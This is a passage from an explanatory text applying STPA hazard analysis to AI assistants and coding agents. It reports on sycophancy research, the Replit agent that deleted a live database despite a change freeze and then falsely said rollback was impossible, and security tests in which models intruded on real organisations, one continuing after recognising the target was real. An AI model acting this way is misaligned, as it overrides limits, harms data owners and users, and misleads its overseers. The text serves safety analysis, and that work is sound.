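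User approval can be a good guide to the quality of a response when users can check the result. If a spreadsheet formula gives the wrong total, the user will probably notice and press thumbs-down. Approval is a poor guide for advice about savings or a marriage, because the user may not find out for months whether the advice was good.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) offers some experimental support for the distinction. It reports that people gave an assistant instructed to be objective an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. Discussions averaged 3.57 and 3.28 exchanges respectively, so a developer counting messages would have seen little difference between the two. The discussions were short, and the objective assistant's lower score for respect may partly reflect a cold manner that a designer could improve without making the assistant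 less accurate.

The expert testers had noticed a problem that did not show up in the metrics. Leveson and Thomas note that a process model can be faulty because the controller received correct feedback but discounted it. It is understandable that OpenAI discounted the testers' concern, since most vague worries about tone presumably do not turn out to be real problems. A test that counted sycophantic replies could have supported the concern with evidence that was harder to overrule.

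Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the weights of the reward signals or the test scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed compared with the other changes. The accounts show that the deployment loop worked quickly once the update was public, partly because the old version was still available. But rolling back a model doesn't undo its effect on what users believe. A user who spent that weekend hearing that his business plan was brilliant may have kept believing it.

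### A calculation: when agreement looks like evidence

The conversation loop can change a belief quickly. Suppose the user in example A starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that his trading rule works. Each evening he describes it, and the assistant agrees that it is promising. The assistant would agree whether or not the rule worked.

The user doesn't know this. He assumes that the assistant is 1.5 times as likely to agree if the rule works as it is if the rule doesn't. This number is called a *likelihood ratio*. According to Bayes' rule, he should multiply his odds by it each time he hears a new piece of evidence:

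new odds = old odds × 1.5

A 1 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 99. After 10 agreements, he has multiplied those odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, making them 58 to 99. His belief is now 58 / (58 + 99), or about 37 per cent. It rises to 57 per cent after two more agreements and 97 per cent after 20 in total.

His arithmetic is correct, and he treats each agreement as only weak evidence, but his process model of the assistant is wrong. If the assistant agrees regardless of the truth, the correct likelihood ratio is 1, and his belief should stay at 1 per cent however often he asks. Even if its opinion were informative, ten answers to the same question would not be ten independent pieces of evidence.

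Real people don't update their beliefs this neatly, and the 1.5 is made up. The example shows only that a user can change their mind dramatically without being gullible or hearing a persuasive argument.

### Simulated users and a number puzzle

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a fuller version of this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user starts out giving each of two opposing opinions a 50 per cent chance of being right. In each round she states one of them, picked at random with the probability she currently gives it, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial reply reports one of two true facts at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever evidence would best support the opinion she just stated, even if it is made up. The user treats every reply as impartial.

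Each piece of evidence had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in one direction or the other, as in the illustration, so twelve more replies for the false answer than for the true one are enough to take the user from 50 to 99 per cent confidence in something false. Chandra and colleagues called this a catastrophic spiral and measured how often it happened within 100 rounds, running 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. It almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when 10 per cent of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. The simulated chatbot supported whatever the user said and did not aim to persuade her of anything, so a few early remarks in one direction could determine what she ended up believing.

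Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies. Limiting the chatbot to true facts led to fewer spirals, but it could still choose the facts that suited the user. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better, especially when it flattered them often enough for them to detect it, but moderate sycophancy still misled some of them. When the researchers combined the remedies, selected true facts misled these users more often than invented ones did, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

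The simulation shows that rational users can spiral under these assumptions, but it does not estimate how many real users do. The simulated user has no friends, no other sources of information and no way to test the claim. In that respect, the simulation is closer to example A than to most people's use of a chatbot.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 people, who tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another example. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". An example like 8, 10, 12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so people can't learn from it whether their guess is too narrow.

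| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random examples that fitted the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Had no special instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Gave examples that confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants became slightly more confident, and few found the rule. Batista and Griffiths conclude that a chatbot can mislead people through its choice of examples even when every example is valid.

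This is better evidence than a simulation because it comes from real people, whom the researchers assigned to the different chatbots. But the task was a five-minute puzzle that nobody had strong feelings about. Also, 16.1 per cent of the random-example group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, which may have distorted the comparison somewhat.

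### Transcripts from people who were harmed

Dohnány and colleagues proposed in 2025 that users and chatbots could reinforce each other's beliefs, a process they called bidirectional belief amplification. In 300 simulated conversations of 10 turns each, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played a chatbot. Paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulations with two copies of the same model provide little evidence about human minds.

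*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm in connection with chatbots, many of whom came from a support group. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. The researchers had excluded logs without signs of delusion, so these figures describe conversations that went badly and don't measure how common such conversations are.

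Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same collection to study who was influencing whom. Among the eleven participants whose main model was known, ten had used GPT-4o and one had used GPT-5. The researchers labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning an impossible or highly implausible idea. They then fitted a statistical model in which earlier endorsements made later ones more likely, with an effect that faded over time.

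The statistical model fitted the data much better when it included chatbots' influence on users as well as users' influence on chatbots. Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that soon wore off, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The largest effect overall was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, its earlier endorsements of delusions roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse one, and raised the user's odds by a little under half.

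These results describe a pattern over time and do not prove a cause. If a conversation stays on one subject for hours, the chatbot's messages will resemble its earlier ones even if the earlier ones have no influence on later ones, which may explain some of the apparent self-influence. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment would settle the question better, but deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical. The labels were also imperfect, since human raters disagreed with about a quarter of the automatic labeller's "delusional" labels on chatbot messages.

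Even so, the finding shows why the control diagram for example A should have a separate arrow for the assistant's own earlier replies and the note saved from one of them. These return to the assistant alongside the user's messages as if they were feedback, but they contain no new information from outside the conversation. Without a separate arrow, the diagram can easily hide this difference. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after writing something harmful, as well as whether it avoids doing so in the first place.

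Newer models do better on some of these measures. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 affected users and had other models write the next reply to each. Behaviours such as endorsing a delusion appeared in about 16 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies and about 50 per cent of GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced more replies that cultivated a personal relationship than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

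Longer conversations made several problems worse. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the input, a model failed to discourage self-harm in users who had expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent. A developer that tests only short conversations would miss this increase.

The method replays a fixed transcript, so a new model's reply never affects what the user writes next. A real user who received a more sceptical answer might have calmed down, argued, or switched to a more agreeable chatbot. The test can therefore compare how models respond to someone already in a spiral, but it can't show whether a newer model would have prevented the spiral.

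## Unsafe control actions in text and tool calls

The conversation in example A lasted six weeks, and it is hard to identify which reply caused the harm. Most of the assistant's replies would have been harmless at another time, or to a user with no savings to invest. In the third step of STPA, the analyst takes one control action at a time and works out the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard.

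### Four types and five parts

Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action (UCA) as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. There are four types:

1. The controller does not give the command, and this leads to a hazard.
2. The controller gives the command, and this leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a command that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
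4. The controller stops the command too soon or applies it for too long.

The fourth type applies only to commands that have a duration. An autobrake holds the brakes on for some time, so it can release them too soon. A flight crew's command to switch off the brake control unit has no duration, so the analyst marks the fourth column "not applicable". If the crew leaves the unit off for too long, the analyst records the problem under the command to switch it on again.

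The second type also covers commands of the wrong strength or direction. An autobrake may brake too gently on landing, or brake unevenly so that the aircraft turns.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". This is easy to accept, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong only in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim covers only the categories, so an analyst can fill in every column of the table and still miss a command or a context.

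A written unsafe control action (UCA) has five parts. In "the autobrake provides the brake command during a normal take-off [H-4.3]", they are the source (the autobrake), the type (provides), the control action (the brake command), the context (during a normal take-off) and the link to a hazard ([H-4.3]). H-4.3 is the hazard that the aircraft slows down after it is too late for the crew to abandon the take-off safely.

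The context matters most in describing an unsafe control action, because engineers would not build in a command that was always unsafe. A common mistake is to give the outcome instead of the context. A designer who reads "The assistant encourages the user, who loses his savings" can't tell when the assistant should have stopped encouraging him.

Linking each unsafe control action to a hazard can show that the first step missed a hazard. For example, mocking a user's spelling doesn't lead to any of H-1 to H-3, so an operator who objects to mockery needs to add a hazard that covers it.

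An unsafe control action stays on the list even if a safeguard might prevent the harm. The user's bank might block the transfer, or his sister might talk him out of it, but Leveson and Thomas would still list the assistant's encouragement, because the bank's check may fail and nobody would deliberately design the assistant to rely on it.

### When text is a control action

A tool call that the scaffold runs immediately is clearly a control action. Replies to people are harder to classify. A workable rule is to count a reply as a control action if it directs a person to do something or predictably changes what that person does. This rule goes somewhat beyond Leveson and Thomas, who do not count influence alone as control.

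There are good arguments for counting some replies as control actions. Control can consist only of words, since air traffic controllers issue instructions by voice and airlines control their crews partly through written procedures. A reply can also be a control action when the user is free to ignore it, because control does not require obedience. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, replies measurably affected people's confidence, though the puzzle did not show an effect on what people do with their money.

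The main argument against counting an assistant's praise as a control action is that the assistant has no authority over the user, so the praise may only be a signal that triggers a response, like a pilot's declaration of an emergency. Control also involves decisions made for a purpose, and an assistant that agrees with everyone is not obviously steering users towards anything. A practical objection is that nearly every sentence influences somebody a little, so if influence were enough, the list of control actions would never end and analysts could no longer distinguish commands from feedback.

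The rule excludes most replies, which answers the practical objection. Telling a user when a film comes out does not count as a control action unless something depends on it. "Move the money on Monday" counts because it directs the user, and "The rule looks sound" counts when he has just written that he will invest if the assistant agrees. "Predictably" has to mean predictable beforehand, from the conversation or from tests, because otherwise any reply that preceded a disaster would count as a control action in hindsight.

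The rule doesn't resolve the objection about authority, which is harder to answer. It disregards who is formally in charge so that the third step's questions about timing and duration can be applied to the conversation.

The same sentence can be a control action in one context and a passing remark in another. This is awkward for STPA, which normally uses context to decide whether a control action is unsafe, not whether it is a control action at all. The simplest solution is to list "agree with a claim" as one of the assistant's control actions, then use context to identify when it is unsafe.

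The rule also applies to tool calls that wait for the engineer's approval. If she approves every proposal within a second, the analyst should treat each proposal as a command, because it predictably leads to the action.

### The two examples, action by action

The first table covers the assistant in example A. Its entries omit the source because it is always the assistant. The assistant's memory is a tool, so saving a note is a control action under any definition.

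| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with a claim | No hazard found | UCA-1: agrees with a false claim when the user has said he will act on it [H-1] | No separate entry, since UCA-1 applies at any time | Not applicable to a single reply |
| Correct a false claim | Does not correct the claim when the user has said he will act on it [H-1] | Corrects it in half a sentence amid a page of praise when the user is about to invest [H-1] | Corrects it only after the user has begun to move his savings [H-1] | Drops the correction when the user objects, while he still plans to act on the claim [H-1] |
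| Play a character | No hazard found | Starts answering as a trader when the user is asking about his real savings [H-1] | No separate entry | UCA-2: keeps up a role-play after the user has begun to take it as real [H-1] |
| Save a note | Does not save a correction when an older note still records the false claim as true [H-1] | Saves "the rule works" when nobody has tested the rule [H-1] | Saves the correction only after the old note has supported another evening's advice [H-1] | Not applicable to a single note |

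The context of UCA-2 can include the user's belief because that belief is part of the process the assistant affects. The rule against putting beliefs in the context concerns those of the controller that acts, which here is the assistant. An analyst would still want an observable sign of the user's belief, such as a question about today's prices.

The correction row shows why omissions need their own column. An assistant that changes the subject whenever the trading rule comes up never agrees with anything false, so it would pass a test for UCA-1 even though the user still goes ahead.

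The second table covers the coding agent in example B.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete records | Does not delete a copy of customers' addresses that it left in a folder open to contractors [H-3] | UCA-3: issues a delete command on live data that no approval covers [H-2] | Deletes test records after the engineer's release of them has ended [H-2] | Not applicable to a single command |
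| Migrate data to a new table | No hazard found | Migrates orders when the engineer released only the product descriptions [H-2] | Removes the old table before it has copied every order [H-2] | UCA-4: stops a data migration halfway, with orders split between two tables [H-2] |
| Send data outside the company | No hazard found | Sends order records to a testing service that has no right to the addresses [H-3] | Sends a sample of orders before removing the names [H-3] | Keeps sending addresses to a delivery firm after its contract has ended [H-3] |
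| Restore a backup | No new hazard, though an earlier loss may become permanent | Restores last week's backup over orders placed since [H-2] | Restores a backup before the engineer has paused new orders [H-2] | Stops halfway, with old and new orders mixed [H-2] |

The link between UCA-4 and H-2 isn't obvious, so it needs a comment, as Leveson and Thomas recommend. The engineer released the orders for change so that they could be moved completely, not left indefinitely in two incomplete tables. UCA-4 also means that the engineer could produce the hazard by stopping the agent halfway through a migration, even though stopping it is usually the cautious choice.

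The engineer's stop command therefore also needs an entry, in a separate table for her control actions. That table might also include releasing "old test records" when real orders match that description, or approving a deletion before she has seen which rows it selects.

The ordinary software around the model also needs a table of unsafe control actions, because some hazards don't depend on what the model writes. For the hazard analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, these include a call to the model that the tool never logs and governing principles that change between runs.

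### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent did almost exactly what UCA-3 describes. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr (Fortune, 2025), was building an app with Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want to an AI agent. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

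Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters to the agent. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent afterwards, it acknowledged a directive of "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". So the command had not been approved.

In a 20 July post that NDTV reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Much of the rest of the account comes from the customer's side. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its queries came back empty, but doesn't reproduce the commands it ran. The UCA applies whether or not the agent "panicked", because its context is the freeze and the missing approval.

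According to SaaStr, the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr recovered its data, but reports that the false information nearly prevented this.

That reply belongs in the table for example B as "the agent tells the engineer that a deletion is permanent when a backup exists and she is deciding what to do [H-1]". It involved no tool call. A message from the agent to the engineer is feedback on the control diagram, so an analyst who examined only commands would have left the reply out of this step. It is probably the best real example of why some text should count as a control action.

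An analyst could have written UCA-3, "the agent deletes live data without approval", before the incident without any special insight. But it might not have helped, because SaaStr's team had never imagined that the development database and the live one were the same. For it to help, somebody would have had to ask how the agent could tell which data was live, or whether the command could reach live data at all. Replit's main remedy was to give each app two databases and restrict the agent to the development one by default.

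### How contexts multiply

UCA-3 names two conditions, that the data is live and that no approval covers it. Other conditions might matter as well. With four yes/no conditions, the delete command has 2⁴ = 16 contexts:

- Is the data live?
- Does an approval cover every record that the command selects?
- Is a freeze in force?
- Is there a working backup?

In each context the agent may give the command or not, which makes 32 cases.

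An analyst who lists unsafe control actions (UCAs) from memory will examine only a few and may miss important ones. Thomas, in *Extending and automating a Systems-Theoretic hazard analysis for requirements generation and analysis*, observed that people had been applying STPA ad hoc, and he supplied a rigorous procedure. The analyst lists the conditions that affect a control action and the values each can take, then draws up a *context table* with a row for every combination. For each row, the analyst decides whether giving the command would be hazardous, whether its timing could make it hazardous, and whether withholding it would be hazardous.

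For the delete command and H-2, the 16 rows reduce to four groups:

| Approval covers the records | Freeze in force | Contexts | Is deleting hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | Yes, because the freeze suspends the release |
| Yes | No | 4 | No |

The other two conditions do not affect whether the action is unsafe. A backup is a safeguard, and a safeguard does not make an action safe. Whether the data is live affects how much the company would lose, but H-2 covers any data that its owner has not released, including test records.

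Deleting is therefore hazardous in 12 contexts, and UCA-3 covers only four of them. It omits unapproved deletions of test data, which may matter little. It also omits a case that could be serious, in which the engineer approves a deletion on Monday and the agent carries it out during a freeze on Wednesday. A better entry would be "the agent issues a delete command when no approval covers the records or a freeze is in force [H-2]".

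The drawback is that each further yes/no condition doubles the number of rows. An analyst might reasonably add whether the records are private, whether they are in a folder that outsiders can open, whether another agent is using the same table, whether a migration is running, and whether the engineer is online. These bring the total to nine conditions, which produce 2⁹ = 512 contexts and 1,024 cases for one command, even without considering timing.

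A computer can instantly list 1,024 cases and sort them with a rule like the one above. In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas gives this and automatic checks for completeness and consistency as reasons to formalise STPA. His applications include a radiation therapy machine and adaptive cruise control.

The larger table can also expose conflicts. Suppose the agent has left a copy of customers' addresses in a folder that contractors can open, and no approval covers deleting the copy. Deleting it leads to H-2, and leaving it there leads to H-3. Neither is safe, so the design needs another action, such as restricting access to the folder.

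The table is complete only for the conditions the analyst included. "Does an approval cover every record?" has a yes or no answer in the table, but in example B the approval consists of the words "old test records", and the agent still has to interpret them even when every context is listed.

### Text has no finite list of actions

To build a context table, the analyst must also be able to list the control actions. An autobrake has very few. An assistant that writes a 20-word reply from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could in principle produce 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ different replies. Most would be nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list.

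One option is to group replies by function, as the table for example A does with agreeing, correcting and playing a character. This gives a short list, and each item can have its own context table. But nobody can show that the list is complete, because Leveson and Thomas's proof covers the four types of unsafe control action, not the actions they apply to. An analyst may not think to include asking a leading question, for example, or telling a story about a man who got rich by ignoring his family.

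One reply can also perform several functions. "I love this, though you might test it first" contains both encouragement and a warning, and somebody has to decide which one counts. Such decisions will often be contestable, as they were when Mehta and colleagues labelled messages as delusional.

The other option is to analyse only tool calls, which have names, arguments and logs. Doshi and colleagues did this for their calendar agent. For a product that acts mostly through tools, this covers most of the danger with much less work. But it leaves out the false claim about the rollback in the Replit case and nearly all of example A.

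Tool calls can also be open-ended. A tool for cancelling bookings does one thing, but a coding agent that can run any program it writes can delete a database table without calling anything named "delete". For such an agent, the analyst has to group tool calls by their effect on the data, much as one groups replies by function.

For the furniture retailer, it would probably be enough to analyse the commands that change, remove or send data, and the few kinds of message the engineer relies on when deciding what to do next. Example A needs the functional list, even though that list has gaps.

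### Two early analyses of systems that handle text

*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) analyses a program at the Aerospace Corporation that read managers' weekly reports. One model picked out bad news, and another compared the reports to find problems shared by several customers, such as shortages at launch sites, for a person to review.

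Crombie and Byrne listed four losses, including a failure to spot a real risk, drew 13 control structures, and proposed more than 100 mitigations. Many of the controllers were people, and one hazard was that managers might leave bad news out of their reports. The program only flagged text that others had written, so the question of whether its own words could be control actions hardly came up.

They attribute 69 loss scenarios to UCAs, although their three subtotals add up to 83. They list an inadequate control algorithm, unsafe input from other controllers and controller failures as types of UCA. In Leveson and Thomas's scheme these are causes of UCAs, so the analysis seems to have given little attention to which commands were unsafe and when.

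The Software Engineering Institute's study, *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024), considers a system closer to a modern assistant. It starts with the orders that military commanders and their staffs use to communicate plans. A single order can exceed 100 pages, so a system that answers questions about it might save planners time.

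Besides the language model, such a system has an *embedding model*, which turns text into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that a retrieval agent can find passages with similar meanings.

Schulker's analysis runs through four stages:

1. The loss is a planning decision based on faulty information.
2. The hazard is that the system returns a wrong answer.
3. The behaviours that could produce the hazard lie in the embedding model, the retrieval of context and the language model's response.
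4. The constraints concern how people curate the data, how they test the system automatically, and how often they retrain it.

He expanded the third stage into 17 UCAs. Grouped by source, they are as follows.

| Source | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|
| Embedding model | Gives an incorrect vector, gives it too late, or gives none |
| Retrieval agent | Misses relevant records that exist, returns irrelevant ones, returns records too late, or returns none |
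| Language model | Gives a non-factual response, responds too late, does not respond, or reveals information it is not meant to share |
| Remote interface | Does not pass input to the system |
| System as a whole | Gives access to unauthorised people, responds too late, does not pass its output to the interface, or gives responses that are hard to use |
| Human | Does not oversee the outputs |

Open-ended text requires this kind of functional grouping, which sorts every possible answer under a handful of headings. The list also covers the person who should be checking the model. None of the 17 unsafe control actions concerns duration, which makes sense for a system that answers one question at a time.

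By Leveson and Thomas's standard, though, the entries are incomplete because hardly any includes a context. "Too late" depends on when the planner needs the answer. "Non-factual" fits a wrong date but arguably not a date quoted exactly from an order that has since been replaced, which could mislead a planner just as badly. Without contexts, the entries resemble the lists of component faults in a failure modes and effects analysis. The constraints are closer to areas of work than to conditions that must hold. A constraint in the usual form might be "the system must not give a planner an answer that the current order does not support".

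Schulker used the list mainly to choose tests. Developers already had large collections of benchmarks for language models, and he wanted to know which ones mattered for this product. He marked which classes of metrics were relevant to each of the 17 UCAs. Some classes were irrelevant to the losses. He also found that research on language models did not help measure the risks to cybersecurity and information security, which include unauthorised access and the disclosure of restricted information.

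That finding describes the research as of January 2024. The institute's later work includes *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), which combines wargaming with STPA-SEC, a version of STPA for security.

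## Why unsafe control actions happen, and whether intent matters

UCA-3 describes a coding agent deleting live data that no approval covers, but not how that could happen. In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst writes each possible explanation as a *loss scenario*, a short account of how causes lead to a hazard. The controller's beliefs, which Leveson and Thomas keep out of the wording of an unsafe control action, belong in these scenarios.

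### Where the causes lie

Going round the control loop gives six places to look for causes.

| Place in the loop | What can go wrong | Example with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | The controller chooses badly even though its information is right | Training rewarded finished tasks, so the agent deletes doubtful records when it should ask |
| Process model | The controller takes something false to be true | The agent treats real orders from a trial period as test records |
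| Feedback | Information is wrong, late, misleading or missing | The scaffold shortens a long query result and drops the columns that show payments |
| Commands from other controllers | Another controller gives an unsafe instruction | The operator's system prompt tells the assistant to encourage users' plans |
| Control path | A command arrives late, altered or not at all | A queue holds the agent's delete command until the engineer's release has ended |
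| Controlled process | The process responds wrongly, or somebody else acts on it too | A second agent moves live orders into a table that the first is emptying |

A controller can also break down. If the computer running the agent stops halfway through moving orders to a new table, the result is UCA-4.

The control path is easy to neglect because the controller may have done nothing wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who set a mechanical lock to keep the bomb bay door from closing while he was in its path. People in the cockpit then gave a command to close the door, which stayed pending for several hours. When the worker released the lock, the door closed and killed him. A database can also hold a command until another program has finished with a table. A deletion that was safe when the agent ordered it on Monday may then run on Wednesday, after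 the engineers have started using the records again.

A language model's process model is harder to find than the Mars lander's, which was a stored value. Part of it is plain text in the model's input, such as saved notes and tool results, which anyone with the logs can read. The rest is somewhere in the model's internal computations. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This is useful evidence, but the written reasons may not be the ones that determined the action.

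Restarts can leave a controller with wrong information about the system it controls. One aircraft collision-avoidance system starts up with values that are based on the aircraft being on the ground, so they may be false if pilots reboot it in the air. An agent that resumes work from a summary has a similar problem if the summary records that the engineer approved a deletion but not which one.

It can also be hard to tell a bad control algorithm from a false process model, because the same weights produce both. It helps to correct the agent's information and see whether its action changes. If the agent leaves the orders alone once its input states that customers placed them, the false process model was probably the cause. If it deletes them anyway, the problem is in the control algorithm.

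Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single factors, such as a delayed signal or a loss of power, because such a list leaves out how factors combine and amounts to a failure modes and effects analysis. They also advise analysts to work backwards from the hazards, because nobody can trace the effects of every possible flaw in a complex system.

### Two scenarios in full

To build a scenario around a false belief, the analyst writes down the true state, the controller's belief about it, and the information the controller received. The analyst must then explain how the controller could have received that information given the true state.

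In UCA-3, some of the records are live orders, which the engineer has not released, but the agent takes them to be test records. It has received the phrase "old test records" and a query result in which every row has the label "test". An analyst who asked the sales staff why live orders have that label might learn that the company invited 300 customers to place real orders before the shop opened, and that somebody labelled these "test" to keep them out of the sales figures.

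In the full scenario, the engineer asks the agent to delete old test records. The agent searches for the label, finds 4,000 rows and deletes them all, including the 300 real orders [UCA-3]. The database reports 4,000 deletions, and the agent tells the engineer that it has deleted 4,000 test records. She has read many accurate summaries from this agent and doesn't check. Months later, a customer claims on the guarantee for her sofa, but the company has already overwritten the last backup that contained her order [H-2, L-2].

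Other scenarios could also lead to UCA-3. The engineer may have sent a second message that excluded the trial orders, and the scaffold may have cut it to save space. An outsider may have changed the labels. (Leveson and Thomas extend the analysis to security only by asking how an adversary could produce each flaw.) Or the agent may find payment details in the rows, write that some of the orders could be real, and delete them anyway because stopping to ask would leave the task unfinished. Correcting the labels would not prevent this last deletion, because its cause is in the control algorithm.

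In UCA-1, nobody has tested the trading rule and the user is about to invest his savings in it, but in the assistant's process model, the rule works.

In the first week, the user reported three winning trades. The assistant called the rule promising and saved the note "the rule works", without recording how little evidence supported it. The scaffold has put that note at the top of every conversation since, next to the user's request for a more positive tone. In the sixth week, he writes that he will move his savings on Monday unless the assistant sees a problem. The input now contains the note and the request but no losing trades, because he has stopped mentioning them. The assistant replies that the rule looks sound [UCA-1]. He counts this as one more opinion in the rule's favour and moves his savings [H-1, L-2].

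Several causes combine here. The process model contains a false note, the feedback omits the losing trades, and the user, who is also a controller, has asked for a positive tone. Deleting the note might not be enough, since the user's account of the trades would still be one-sided. The model could be even more likely to agree if it had been trained on users' approval, as in the GPT-4o update, or had drifted into the trader's persona, but the scenario could occur without either.

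### Security tests that reached real companies

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) disclosed that three of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Each test sets a fictional scenario in which the model has to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. After OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached a real organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April.

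Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the hidden information. The test machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

For most of each run, the models treated every system they could reach as part of the exercise. Such tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not a clear sign that something was wrong. But signs that the targets were real did appear, and the models responded differently:

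- An internal research model concluded late in its run that its target had nothing to do with the exercise and was real. It then stopped.
- Mythos 5 wrote early on that its planned action would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, and did not return to the question.
- Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company it had reached was real, and continued.

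The people around the models lacked information as well.

| Controller | What it took to be true | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The models | Every system they could reach belonged to the exercise | A list of the systems in scope, and a true statement about the internet |
| Anthropic and Irregular | The test machines had no internet connection | A check of every connection before the tests, and live monitoring of the logs |
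| The affected organisations | Presumably, that nobody had entered their systems | Any sign of the intrusion (the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed it) |

An analyst could write an unsafe control action for Anthropic, such as "Anthropic starts a security test without its usual safeguards when the test machines can reach the internet". The models ran without the filters and monitoring used in released products because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models themselves could do. Anthropic argues that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

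The false statement explains much of what happened, but not all. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic says the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, which would be a second false belief. But Anthropic describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs, though it later uses it to explain all four. In the other two, the fault may lie in the control algorithm. Anthropic also judged that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

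In September, Anthropic published a reassessment of four incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic named two faults in the models. "Biased reasoning" means interpreting evidence selectively to justify the model's actions, and "recklessness" means continuing a task even when that could cause harm. In STPA's terms, biased reasoning corrupts the process model and recklessness is a flaw in the control algorithm.

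Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The misconfiguration can't explain this case, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

Anthropic's own feedback also had a gap, because its July review missed the batch of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which happened in January. SecurityWeek reports that the company came across the batch in August while gathering material for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation. The later search covered about 481 million transcripts.

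Anthropic has an interest in an explanation that mainly blames a configuration error, and it relies heavily on the models' written reasoning to conclude what they believed. It acknowledges that three incidents are not a controlled comparison between models. The facts about the prompt, the connection and the missing checks are more certain than the account of why each model acted as it did, and they are what an analyst would most need to prevent a repeat.

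### Loss of control as a broken constraint

The December 2025 paper by Barrett and colleagues defines "loss of control" broadly. A system is safe while it stays within its safety constraints, and its controllers have lost control if it moves outside them despite the controls meant to keep it there. This covers much more than a machine escaping from its makers, perhaps for good, which is what the term suggests to many people. By this definition, Anthropic lost control of its tests when they reached a real company, whatever the models were trying to do. The operator in example A also lost control when the assistant endorsed the trading rule.

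The definition allows analysts to describe a small accident and a catastrophe in the same terms, but it blurs a distinction that other definitions keep. The International AI Safety Report, for instance, reserves "loss of control" for cases with no clear way of regaining control. That excludes a wrongly deleted order that the retailer restores from a backup in ten minutes.

Barrett and colleagues consider people who supervise a system that contains an AI, and sort the causes of lost control into four classes:

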